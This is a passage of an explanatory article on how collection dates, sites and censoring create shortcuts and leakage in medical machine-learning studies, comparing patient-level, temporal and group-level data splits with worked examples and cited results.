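Data from a single study can differ by collection period even if the study's plan never changes, because clinics replace their X-ray machines and staff change. Practices also differ between sites. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee arthritis whose images researchers now use widely, X-rayed its volunteers at multiple clinical centres over several years.

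A team led by Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, used knee X-rays to show how easily a neural network learns shortcuts. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the team trained a small standard network to predict from the X-rays whether people often ate refried beans or drank beer. Its AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although nothing in a knee reliably shows what a person eats or drinks. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* presents the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*, as a warning about accurate but misleading results.

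The clinical centre is one possible explanation. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same type on the Osteoarthritis Initiative's images and found that it could identify the centre. They describe the centre as a potential shortcut for predicting patients' outcomes. If people near one centre drink more beer than people near another, a model that can identify the centre can predict beer drinking better than chance.

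By the formula from the clinic example, a two-way cue that the model detects perfectly needs a gap of 26 percentage points between *a* and *b* to produce an AUC of 0.63, and a gap of 46 to produce an AUC of 0.73. For beer, the larger gap could mean that 73% of the drinkers but only 27% of the non-drinkers went to one group of centres. Regional tastes probably don't differ that much, so the network may well have combined several cues. One candidate is the patient's sex, since men drink more beer on average and tend to have larger knees. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognize sex in chest X-rays even from new hospitals. Part of the beer result could therefore come from a real property of the patient that is associated with drinking, rather than from the equipment.

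The year of the X-ray may also have contributed, as Brandon Hill suggested, but we can't tell from the two AUCs how much. In a study of arthritis, the year can become tied to the label even if nobody makes a mistake, because the volunteers grow older. Later X-rays show more damaged knees, and if a centre replaces its machine halfway through, the new machine will have photographed more of them. Labels can also become tied to dates because people who join a study late have less time to receive a diagnosis before it ends.

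### Convenience and poor records

Collection dates became tied to labels largely for practical reasons. The older chest X-rays were free to download, and the outside mammograms came from collections that already had confirmed diagnoses. A study with several centres can recruit more people than a single centre. The ovarian cancer experiments are a partial exception, because the laboratory deliberately ran some samples in a fixed order. Random order would have required some extra work from Spielman's and Petricoin's laboratories, but it would have prevented the disputes about their data. Akey and colleagues recommend either randomizing or balancing the groups with respect to processing time.

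For existing data, finding the collection dates depends on the records, which are often poor. Akey and colleagues found the processing dates only because the machine had written them into the raw files. Baggerly and colleagues had no such dates for the first ovarian set, so they had to infer the change of procedure from the shape of the curves. X-rays cropped from journal figures have usually lost their original file headers, but mammography files often keep theirs, so researchers can audit them for dates and equipment.

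DeGrave and colleagues want authors to routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, and Baggerly and colleagues ask for the order in which a laboratory ran its samples. A general assurance in a methods section is a poor substitute for these details, because readers who relied on the published descriptions by Spielman's and Petricoin's groups would have concluded that both had mixed their samples properly.

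## What does splitting by patient fix, and what does it leave?

Splitting by patient stops a model from labelling test images by recognising people from the training set, as with the scar in the clinic example. Stopping this leak can lower reported accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. The split does not remove an era confound.

### How a model recognises a patient

A brain MRI scan is three-dimensional, and many researchers cut it into flat slices to get more training images. Neighbouring slices look almost the same. Suppose the training set holds the 40th slice of one woman's brain, with the label "Alzheimer's", and the test set holds the 41st. The model can match the two and repeat the label without learning what the disease does to a brain.

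A model can also recognise the same patient in separate images. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. Models can pick up identity even when they aren't trained to identify people. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested such general-purpose networks, which turn a brain scan into a list of numbers, and found that the numbers were enough to re-identify patients, at a rate above 0.9 for one of the riskiest networks.

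Recognising the person can even be easier than recognising the disease. In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) used heart MRI images of 45 people who were either healthy or had one of three heart conditions. When images of the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, their network put 2.06% of the test images in the wrong group. When the task was to identify the person instead, it was wrong for only 1.53%, despite having 45 options. On people who were not in the training set, it put 46.80% of images in the wrong group, but this figure is rough because the test included only one person from each group.

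Researchers can also measure how well a model performs using identity alone. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled the diagnoses among the people in a dataset. All recordings of one person still shared a label, but the label was unrelated to their health. They then split the recordings at random and trained a classifier on the shuffled labels. With voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the AUCs for shuffled labels centred on 0.95. Training on the true diagnoses gave no better results, so there was little sign that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's. With recordings of finger tapping, the true diagnoses did give better results than the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about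 the people.

### How much the leak adds to a score

The cleanest measurements come from training the same network on the same data and changing only the split. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues did this in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), using scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people. In another experiment, they gave each person a random diagnosis.

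*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The first used five-minute recordings from 98 subjects, cut into two-second pieces. Half of the subjects had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and the other half had complained of memory problems but showed no impairment when tested. The second used a network to find epileptic seizures in the recordings of 14 patients.

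Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, examined a popular public dataset of retinal scans with four classes. In the test set supplied with the dataset's second version, 92% of the images came from people who were also in the training set. The third version has no such overlap.

| Task | Accuracy, same people on both sides | Accuracy, people kept apart |
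| --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's from brain MRI (Yagis and colleagues) | 94.2% | 66.0% |
| The same scans with random diagnoses | 95.9% | 53.4% |
| Alzheimer's from EEG (Brookshire and colleagues) | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures from EEG | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Retinal disease, version 2 (Tampu and colleagues) | 91.1% | 66.9% |

In the row with random diagnoses, the network could only predict the labels by recognizing whose brain it was, and it still scored 96%. A score of 94% on the real diagnoses is therefore no evidence that a network can detect Alzheimer's disease. The 66% is modest evidence that it can, since guessing would give 50%. In the EEG study, when no person's data was in both the training and test sets, the 95% confidence interval ran from 43.1% to 64.8%, so that network may have learned nothing useful about dementia.

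Performance fell less for seizure detection because each patient's recording contains both seizures and normal activity. The network couldn't attach a single label to each person, though it could still learn what a particular person's seizures look like.

Small datasets make the problem worse. When Yagis and colleagues cut their dataset from 200 people to 34, the same network's accuracy rose from 94% to 99% with slices split at random, but fell from 66% to 54% with slices split by person. Someone who compared only the inflated scores from the random split would conclude that less data had produced a better model.

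Scores may also drop because people differ a lot from one another. A training set that leaves out a person may then lack a pattern the model needs for that person, and the score from splitting by patient would be too pessimistic. Max Little raised this objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange between two peer reviewers and the team whose paper they had reviewed. That paper, *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017), had urged researchers not to put the same person's data in both the training and test sets when they evaluate diagnostic models.

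Little's explanation can't account for the results with random diagnoses, because there was no pattern of disease to miss. It may account for part of the drop elsewhere. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of it in their Parkinson's data, but the effect was too small to explain the whole difference. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks fitted the training set far better than the test set when they split by patient, and that more work on narrowing this gap might have raised the 66%.

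Overlap between the training and test sets doesn't always raise a score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a widely used set of brain-tumour scans had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing the 460 raised the average accuracy of nine networks by less than one percentage point. The near-duplicates therefore added little to the scores, but this doesn't rule out patient leakage. The researchers could trace 201 test images to a patient, and for 192 of them the training set contained another slice from the same person. Removing near-duplicates leaves most such slices in place.

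### Why the era survives the split

A hypothetical hospital has two images of each of 200 patients. It photographed 90 healthy patients and 10 sick ones in the first era, and 10 healthy patients and 90 sick ones in the second. We can compare two models that use no signs of the disease. One identifies the patient and repeats their label if they were in the training set, and otherwise guesses. The other identifies the era and labels every image from the first era "healthy" and every image from the second "sick".

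If the researchers randomly put 320 of the 400 images in the training set, the other image of a test patient has a 320 in 399 chance of being there, so the first model recognises the person about 80% of the time. It classifies all of those cases and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of about 90%. The second model is also 90% accurate, because it correctly classifies the 90 healthy people from the first era and the 90 sick people from the second, or 180 of 200.

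Suppose they split by patient, with 160 patients for training and 40 for testing. If the 40 have the same mix as the whole, they include 18 healthy and 2 sick people from the first era, and 2 healthy and 18 sick people from the second. The first model was not trained on any of these 40 patients, so its predictions are no better than chance. The second model is right about 36 of the 40, the same 90% as before.

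| Rule | Split by image | Split by patient | New patients, era unrelated to disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, same label | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Second era means sick | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The last column is for the case where each era has equal numbers of healthy and sick people, so the era rule misclassifies half of the people in each era.

The proportions match those in the less tidy version of the clinic example, so the era rule has an AUC of 0.90 here too. Within either era, it gives everyone the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. Its accuracy within each era is still 90%, because nine out of ten people in each era have the same diagnosis. Researchers who reported only accuracy could examine the two eras separately and notice nothing wrong.

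A patient-level split makes the test patients independent of the training patients, in that the identities of the people in one group give the model no information about any individual in the other. But both groups come from the same collection, in which 90% of the people from the second era are sick. The probability of disease given the era is therefore the same in both groups, apart from chance variation, and a model that learns this relationship in training can use it in the test.

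Recruiting more patients on the same schedule doesn't help either. Individuals do become harder to tell apart, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the AUC from identity alone fell as they added people. But the link between era and disease stays just as strong, so a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

### Confounds that survived in practice

The breast thermography study had also split its data by patient, and the year still predicted the diagnosis. A hip fracture study shows more directly how a confound can remain after such a split. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on X-rays from 6,768 patients and tested it on 2,256 others. Together these make up the 9,024 patients in the dataset, so no patient was in both sets. The network detected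 fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

The researchers then built smaller test sets by matching patients with and without a fracture. When they matched on traits such as age, sex, weight and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the request as a priority, it fell to 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The network seems to have relied mostly on patients' traits and the circumstances of the X-ray.

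The scan date was one of the hospital variables in the study, but we can't tell how much it contributed. A network could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the image, but its predictions of the scan year explained only 39% of the variation. The matched test set was also small, with 411 images. The result doesn't hold for every fracture detector. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar check on another team's model, with fewer variables available for matching, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

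In pathology, the way an institution stains and scans tissue can leave a mark on all its images. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked a set of questions about microscope slides. They found that the training and test sets had no patients in common, but every institution in the test set also appeared in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues also used two pretrained networks to measure how similar slides are. Slides from the same patient were much more similar than slides from different institutions, but slides from different patients at the same institution showed about two-thirds of that extra similarity in one network and three-quarters in the other. Only the remainder is specific to the patient, so splitting by patient leaves most of the resemblance between the two sides of the split. Some of this resemblance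 probably comes from the tissue itself, since a site code in this archive usually goes with one type of cancer. The comparison therefore overstates how much staining and scanning contribute.

The brain-tumour benchmark has a flaw much closer to the 200-patient example. Its creators took the images without tumours from one source and most of the images with tumours from others. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on properties of the image files, such as size and dimensions, without showing it any anatomy. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.959. Splitting these images by patient would help, but the images without tumours would still come from their own source in both the training and test sets.

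### Does the phrase give readers false assurance?

Little imagined a dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the sick ones, so a model can use signs of ageing to predict the disease. He wrote that subject-wise cross-validation (CV), which keeps each person's data on one side of the split, doesn't fix this, and he worried that readers might believe a study's results "solely because it uses subject-wise CV according to prescription". Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, supported splitting by person for diagnosis, but agreed that changing the split can at most measure the effect of a confound, not remove it.

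Saeb and his co-authors replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on new patients, so a test must use new patients too. Otherwise, they said, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They were right, and this doesn't conflict with Little's point about age. Brookshire and colleagues' EEG data come close to Little's imagined case, since their subjects with dementia were on average ten years older than the others. Splitting by patient left that difference in place, though the network seems to have relied little on it, because it scored only 53%.

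A review by Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, suggests that many researchers split their data by patient but take no further precautions. They checked whether 44 studies kept each person on one side of the split, tested the model on an independent dataset, and controlled for confounders such as age, sex and scanner. Only 2 of the 44 did all three.

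The reviewers rated 27 of the 44 studies as having a low risk of leakage, which required explicit confirmation that the researchers had split the data by person. But 35 of the 44 controlled for no confounders. Only 17 studies were outside the low-risk group, so at least 18 of the low-risk studies controlled for none. The review's list of technical confounders includes the scanner, imaging protocol and site, which can all change over time, but it doesn't include the collection date.

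The low-risk studies reported a mean accuracy of 78.5%, against 97.1% for the six studies with a high risk of leakage. The lower figure is more believable, but it may still overstate what the models can do, because in most of these studies a difference in age, scanner or era could account for part of the accuracy. The two groups of studies also used different data, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the split.

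Young and colleagues report that the share of studies that split their data by patient rose from 33% in 2016–2019 to 71% in 2022–2023, although the earlier figure means little because it represents one study out of three. Throughout the period, only 15–20% of studies tested on independent datasets. Overlap between training and test data also persists. *CTSCAN* (2026) reports that scores for outlining structures in chest CT scans dropped sharply once the same cases no longer appeared in both sets.

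None of these studies measured what readers conclude from the phrase "patient-level split", so the false assurance is plausible but unproven. The phrase is still useful, because without it a high score on data with several images per person may mean nothing. The 2024 version of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, has an item called "disjoint partition level", according to *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*. But an author can truthfully answer "patient" even when all the data from healthy people came from one period and all the data from sick people came from another.

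Some researchers also choose a patient-level split over a time-based one. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) calls it more rigorous than the time-based splits in some earlier studies, which allowed the same patient on both sides. That criticism is fair, but a split can separate both patients and periods. The paper also gives a second reason, which is harder to address. Public datasets often shift their dates to protect patients' privacy, so outside readers may have no reliable way to check whether the healthy and sick patients come from different periods.

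## Does splitting by date or source expose the problem?

Splitting by date or source can expose an era confound, because a shortcut that works in one period or dataset may fail in another. But the held-out period or dataset has to contain both healthy and sick people. Even then, a drop in the score doesn't show what caused it.

### What each split tests

A group-level split keeps each group, such as a hospital, source dataset or period, entirely in either the training data or the test data. A temporal split is a group-level split that trains on earlier data and tests on later data. In *leave-one-group-out* testing, researchers train on every group but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* did this with 11 treatment sites, and researchers who build filters for harmful prompts do it with whole datasets.

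In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is in use and choose the split accordingly.

| Split | Can the model handle... |
| --- | --- |
| By image | another image of people it trained on? |
| By patient | new people from the same collection? |
| By date | data from a later period? |
| Leave one hospital or dataset out | a source it has never seen? |
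| By patient and date | new people in a later period? |

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose all 11 sites in Uganda had changed their equipment in the same year, and most of the sick people came after the change. A model could learn the era shortcut from ten sites and use it successfully on the eleventh. The sites also belong to one network, and according to the study, leaving one out doesn't show how the model would perform elsewhere.

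Repeating a random split doesn't expose the problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports that ten random splits of a ship's fuel records gave almost identical errors. In every split, nearly all the test readings were taken close in time to readings in the training set, so all ten tests were too easy.

To split by patient and date together, researchers pick a cut-off date, train on images from before it, and test on later images of patients who aren't in the training set. This makes the test set smaller because it excludes returning patients.

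Readers can't rely on the labels "internal validation" and "external validation" to tell whether a study split its data by date or by source. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney care, counts a temporal split within one hospital's data as internal validation. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, a review of knee-replacement studies, counts temporal validation as external, and *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* places it between the two. "Externally validated" can therefore mean tested on later patients from the same hospital, possibly with the same equipment.

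### The children's chest X-rays

Kermany and colleagues released a much-used dataset of children's chest X-rays in 2018, with 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and a fixed test set of 624. Each image has the label "normal" or "pneumonia". Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found that the official test set differs from the training images in ways that nobody has documented. It therefore works rather like a group-level split. (Vangala also led the study of the brain-tumour benchmark, which used file properties in a similar way.)

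The researchers trained a classifier on file properties alone: image dimensions and proportions, file size, colour mode and JPEG compression settings. It received no pixels, so it had no information about the lungs. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool. When they trained it on the whole pool and tested it on the official test set, its balanced accuracy was 0.496, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

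In the training pool, the files of normal images differ systematically from those of pneumonia images, and the difference doesn't carry over to the test set. A random split of the pool puts the same difference in both the training and held-out images, so a model that uses it scores higher on the held-out images.

Some researchers merge the official training and test images and split them again at random, which hides the shortcut. According to Vangala and colleagues, Stephen and co-authors reported an accuracy of 0.937 after doing this in 2019, and Kundu and co-authors reported 0.988 from pooled cross-validation in 2021. The official test set is the one part of the dataset that exposes the shortcut, but it makes up only about a tenth of the merged images. Even if the file rule stayed useless on that tenth, its balanced accuracy on the merged data would still be above 0.9. This doesn't prove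 that the models in the two studies used the shortcut.

Vangala and colleagues also measured how much the images themselves differ between sets. They ran each image through a pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on the output to tell which set the image came from.

| Sets to tell apart | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Training pool and official test set, all images | 0.697 |
| The same, normal images only | 0.898 |
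| The same, pneumonia images only | 0.664 |
| The same, all images, with set labels shuffled | 0.503 |
| The researchers' own training and validation sets | 0.542 |

Near-duplicate images don't explain these results, because no test image had a close match in the training pool at the researchers' main threshold.

The last row shows a limit of this kind of check. The researchers made those two sets by splitting the training pool by patient, and the sets look almost the same, yet file properties predict the diagnosis almost perfectly in this pool. Comparing training and test images can reveal a difference between the two sides of a split, but it will miss a shortcut that is equally available on both.

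Eight pretrained networks, fully retrained on the X-rays, reached AUCs of 0.893 to 0.974 on the official test set, where the file rule was useless, so they did learn something that carries over. But at the cut-offs chosen on validation data, they wrongly labelled between 33% and 44% of the normal test images as pneumonia, while catching at least 96% of the real cases. This fits the finding that the normal images differ most between the two sets. The networks may have learned to recognise the normal training images partly by how they were produced or stored, or the healthy children in the test set may really look different, for instance because their ages differ.

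The AUCs of the eight networks differ by up to 0.081 in the paper's table, but the paper gives the spread as 0.026. This discrepancy affects its claim that how a network is trained changes the score more than which network is used. Retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer changed the AUC by 0.044 on average, which is more than 0.026 but less than 0.081. The results from the file classifier don't depend on this comparison.

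Nobody knows why the official test set is different, because the published records don't list when, where or how the hospital took each image, or how it was processed afterwards. Possible causes include a different collection period and a different export procedure for each batch of files. The experiment with file properties also doesn't show that any network used the same shortcut, since the networks received pixels rather than file sizes.

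Vangala and colleagues recommend that researchers report seven things along with a score:

- how they split the data
- whether they retrained the whole pretrained network or only its last layer
- the cut-off for a positive answer, and how they chose it
- a measure that shows the effect of unequal class sizes
- how they calibrated the model's probabilities, and on which data
- the uncertainty of the score, or a proper paired comparison between models
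- where practical, a check for differences between training and test data

These details would have made the published scores on this dataset easier to compare, but they would not necessarily reveal an era confound. The list doesn't include collection dates or a test on file properties, so a study of the breast thermography data could report all seven details and still not mention that the year predicts the diagnosis.

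### Training on the past and testing on the future

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, proposed a more thorough temporal test called EMDOT, which simulates what a hospital could have done at each point in the past. For a hospital that started using a model at the end of 2006, they train the model on data up to 2006 and test it on held-out patients from 2006, then on all patients from 2007, from 2008, and so on. They repeat this for every possible starting year, training once on all the data up to that point and once on only the latest four time points, which are years in some datasets and months in others.

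For comparison, they train a model in the usual way, on randomly chosen patients from the entire period. No hospital could have had this model in 2006, because it was trained on patients who came later.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) added a set of chest X-rays to the five data sources in the first version, which included cancer registries, COVID-19 records and liver transplant lists. In both versions, the standard random split mostly gave a higher AUC than a hospital could have achieved with any model available at the time. The size of the gap varied a lot. Performance changed sharply over the years in the cancer data but stayed fairly stable for intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. The intensive care and X-ray records give only a three-year range for dates, which is too coarse to confirm that performance was stable.

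The choice of split also affected which model looked best. With a random split, a small neural network matched or beat plain logistic regression on all three cancers. But logistic regression did better once the models were about 4 years old for lung cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer.

### How many researchers split by time?

For the 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues also checked how other researchers split their data. At the 2022 Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, 21 of 23 papers split their data without regard to time, and the other two were unclear. Only one of the 20 papers they checked from the 2021 conference split by time. In the journal *Radiology*, 13 of 14 relevant papers split without regard to time, and one didn't explain its split.

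More recent counts cover narrower fields. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* identified 15 studies of this artery disease in which time clearly mattered, and 12 of them used random splits. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies and found no temporal split in any of them. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recorded mishandled groupings in the data in about 27% of 45 cases, but temporal leakage in only about 2%. Temporal leakage usually means a model had access to future information, so the low figure is little evidence of how common era confounds are.

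These reviews suggest that temporal splits are still uncommon in parts of medicine, but they can't show whether practice at the conference has changed since 2022.

### The case against splitting only by date

Splitting by date can leave the same patient in both the training and test sets. In *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020) trained on hospital records up to the end of 2015 and tested on records from August 2016 to August 2017. They knew that some patients appeared in both sets, but argued that an example consists of a patient and a prediction time, and that the prediction times didn't overlap.

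That is a reasonable defence for some of their tasks, because real hospitals do see the same patients again, and the predicted events, such as a long hospital stay, can happen on one visit and not on the next. The defence is much weaker for a lasting condition such as Alzheimer's disease, where a model can repeat a returning patient's earlier diagnosis.

Patients can also appear in both the training and test data of a study that takes some care to separate them. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) set aside the 7% of patients with the most recent first visits as a general test set. But its COVID-19 simulations used all admissions from 2023, including those of patients whose earlier visits were in the training data. Zhou and colleagues avoided this overlap by using one record per patient in every dataset except the X-rays.

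**Shifted dates can make a split by date impossible.** To protect privacy, the publishers of MIMIC-IV, a large set of US hospital records, shifted all of each patient's dates by a random amount. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) explains that this keeps each patient's visits in order but loses the order between patients. The study tried to recover that order using a field it describes as the real year of admission, but Zhou and colleagues say MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range. If the year in that field is also shifted, the study's temporal split may have mixed old and new patients much as a random split would.

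Shifting the dates in the records doesn't remove the signs in the images of when they were taken, so a model could still recognise images from an old scanner.

**Splitting by date can also fill the test set with unusual cases.** *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only trials that had ended. Of the most recently started trials, only the short ones had had time to finish, so splitting by start date would have filled the test set with short, often small trials. The researchers split by completion date instead, which made the sets more alike. The same problem can arise with patients if a study leaves out everyone whose diagnosis is still uncertain.

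### When an era contains only one class

AUC compares sick people with healthy people, so it doesn't exist for a test set with only one of the two. The stronger an era confound is, the more likely this becomes. The breast thermography data are a good example. Suppose the 53 images in the BCD test set were a whole dataset, with the yearly counts inferred earlier, and someone wanted to split them by date:

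| Last training year | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 15 normal, 0 sick | 14 normal, 24 sick |
| 2013 | 28 normal, 2 sick | 1 normal, 22 sick |
| 2014 | 29 normal, 7 sick | 0 normal, 17 sick |

The first cut-off leaves no sick women in the training set. The second leaves only one normal image in the test set, so the AUC depends entirely on how the model scores that image. The third leaves no normal images in the test set, so the AUC can't be computed.

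Leaving out one year at a time isn't much better. Only 2013 and 2014 contain both classes. 2013 provides 26 pairs of a sick and a normal image, and 2014 provides 5. Baygin and colleagues point out that when researchers keep groups whole, the number of groups containing a class limits how many test sets can include it. Adding thousands of images from the same years wouldn't change this limit.

Accuracy on a period with only one class doesn't show whether a model can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. All the images from 2015 or later show sick patients, so a model that labels every patient sick is 100% accurate on them.

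Anyone who holds out whole eras should calculate the AUC separately within each one, because a single AUC for the pooled predictions can be badly misleading. In the 200-patient example, a model that has learned only how common the disease was in its training era would give everyone in the first era a score of 0.9 and everyone in the second a score of 0.1. Its AUC is 0.5 within each era but 0.10 for the two together, because most of the pairs compared are of people from different eras.

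### What a fall in the score can mean

If a model has an AUC of 0.90 with a random split and 0.75 with a temporal one, the drop may be due to the loss of a shortcut, but it may also be due to changes in the disease, the patients or the records.

A score can fall for reasons other than the loss of a shortcut, as it did in the cancer registries studied by Zhou and colleagues. The AUC for predicting five-year survival in lung cancer rose suddenly in 1988, when the registries began recording the extent of the disease in a new set of fields, and stayed high until 2003, when they stopped filling those fields in. A model should use how far a cancer has spread to predict survival, but models that had come to rely on these fields did worse without them. Models trained on the full history held up better than those trained on only the latest four years, possibly because they had also learned to predict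 survival without the fields.

Someone who saw only the drop in 2003 could easily have suspected an era confound. Plotting the model's most important inputs year by year alongside its score explained the drop. This is harder with images, because the model has no named inputs. For their X-rays, Zhou and colleagues could plot only pixel brightness and how common each diagnosis was.

A steady or rising score doesn't rule out a confound. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* reports an AUC of 0.884 on its earlier patients and 0.955 on its later ones. Only 18 of the later patients had hypoxic hepatitis, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and chance could just as easily hide a real fall.

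A temporal split can also fail to expose a shortcut if the association continues after the cut-off. If the clinic with the two cameras kept photographing healthy volunteers with the old one and patients with the new one, a model that relied on the tint would do as well on next year's pictures as on last year's.

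## Can a date predict an outcome it has no influence on?

A date can predict an outcome it has no influence on if a study stops following everyone on the same day. Suppose researchers want to predict who will develop cancer within five years of a scan. A woman scanned two years before the study ended counts as a cancer case if she developed cancer in those two years, but if she didn't, she can't count as a healthy control, because nobody knows whether she will stay healthy for the other three. The most recent scans in the test therefore all belong to women who developed cancer, and a model that recognises recent scans can score well even if it can't detect any signs of cancer risk.

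Xu and colleagues (July 2026) call this fault *administrative-cutoff leakage*. The era confounds described so far arose because researchers collected data from healthy and sick people at different times. This one can arise even if the same mix of people comes for scans every year, so balanced recruitment doesn't prevent it.

### How the end date removes healthy controls

Statisticians call a record *censored* if it stops before the event of interest happens. The patient may have moved away or left the study. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* uses the term *administrative censoring* when the record stops because the follow-up period ended.

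A *fixed-horizon* prediction is about whether an event will happen within a set number of years, *n*. Blanche, Latouche and Viallon (2012), in *Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data*, describe the most natural way to compute an AUC for it, which is to treat people who had the event within *n* years as cases and people who were still free of it at *n* years as controls.

Let *D* be the date of the scan and *τ* the day on which the records end. The available follow-up is

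*A* = *τ* − *D*.

A healthy person can be a confirmed control only if *A* is at least *n*, which means

*D* ≤ *τ* − *n*.

A case doesn't have to meet this condition. The event only has to happen within *n* years and before *τ*.

Suppose a clinic scans a group of 1,000 women on 1 January each year from 2014 to 2020, and its records end on 1 January 2021. In every group, ten women develop cancer each year, so the five-year risk is 5% whatever the scan date. In a test of five-year prediction, a healthy control needs five years of records without cancer, so healthy controls can come only from scans done on or before 1 January 2016.

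| Year of scan | Years of follow-up | Cases | Confirmed controls | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 7 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 960 |
| 2018 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 970 |
| 2019 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| 2020 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 990 |

Four of the seven groups, or 57% of the records, are too recent to be confirmed (*D* > *τ* − *n*). These records can supply cases but no controls.

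The *date-only AUC* uses *D* as the score, as the year alone was used in the breast thermography data. The 100 cases from 2017 onwards are later than all 2,850 controls. The other 150 cases are spread over the same three years as the controls, so the date ranks them no better than chance. The date-only AUC is therefore (100 + 0.5 × 150) / 250 = 0.70, although the date has no influence on the risk.

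The date-only AUC rises with the prediction horizon. It is 0.50 in a one-year test, where every woman has enough follow-up, and 0.54 in a two-year test, where only the 2020 group is too recent to have enough.

Neither splitting by patient nor splitting by date helps, because women scanned from 2017 onwards can enter the test only as cases.

### Why a classifier learns the date

The simplest way to train a five-year classifier is to keep all the cases and drop everyone else whose records stop before five years. If a classifier could infer the date from the clinic's scans, it would learn to give women from 2014–2016 a 5% risk and women from later years a 100% risk, which are the correct percentages for the women left in the training set.

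Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, showed in general that if the inputs reveal when each person's follow-up would end, then with enough data the classifier's estimate of the chance of staying event-free approaches the truth for horizons up to that time and drops to zero for longer ones. They had encountered the problem while predicting when customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. At long horizons, a set of classifiers scored better than a model designed for censored data, a ranking they thought should probably be reversed.

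This fault can occur without a date. Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) tested the same rule of keeping incompletely followed cases and dropping incompletely followed non-cases in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, using models that predicted nausea within three years in patients on medication for depression. They first simulated the missing outcomes so that everyone had complete follow-up, then cut short the follow-up of the sickest patients in the training set. When follow-up was cut short for 90% of the patients, the model had an AUC of 0.916 on its training data but only 0.590 on fully followed test patients. A model trained on everyone reached 0.684 on the same test.

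When the researchers instead cut short the follow-up of 90% of patients at random, the rule did much less damage, with an AUC of 0.721 in training and 0.679 in the test. The inputs contain no information about who is missing at random, so a model can't learn to predict it. Reps and colleagues conclude that a model trained under this rule seems to predict who will either have the outcome or be lost to follow-up. Under a fixed end date, it would predict who will have the outcome or was scanned recently.

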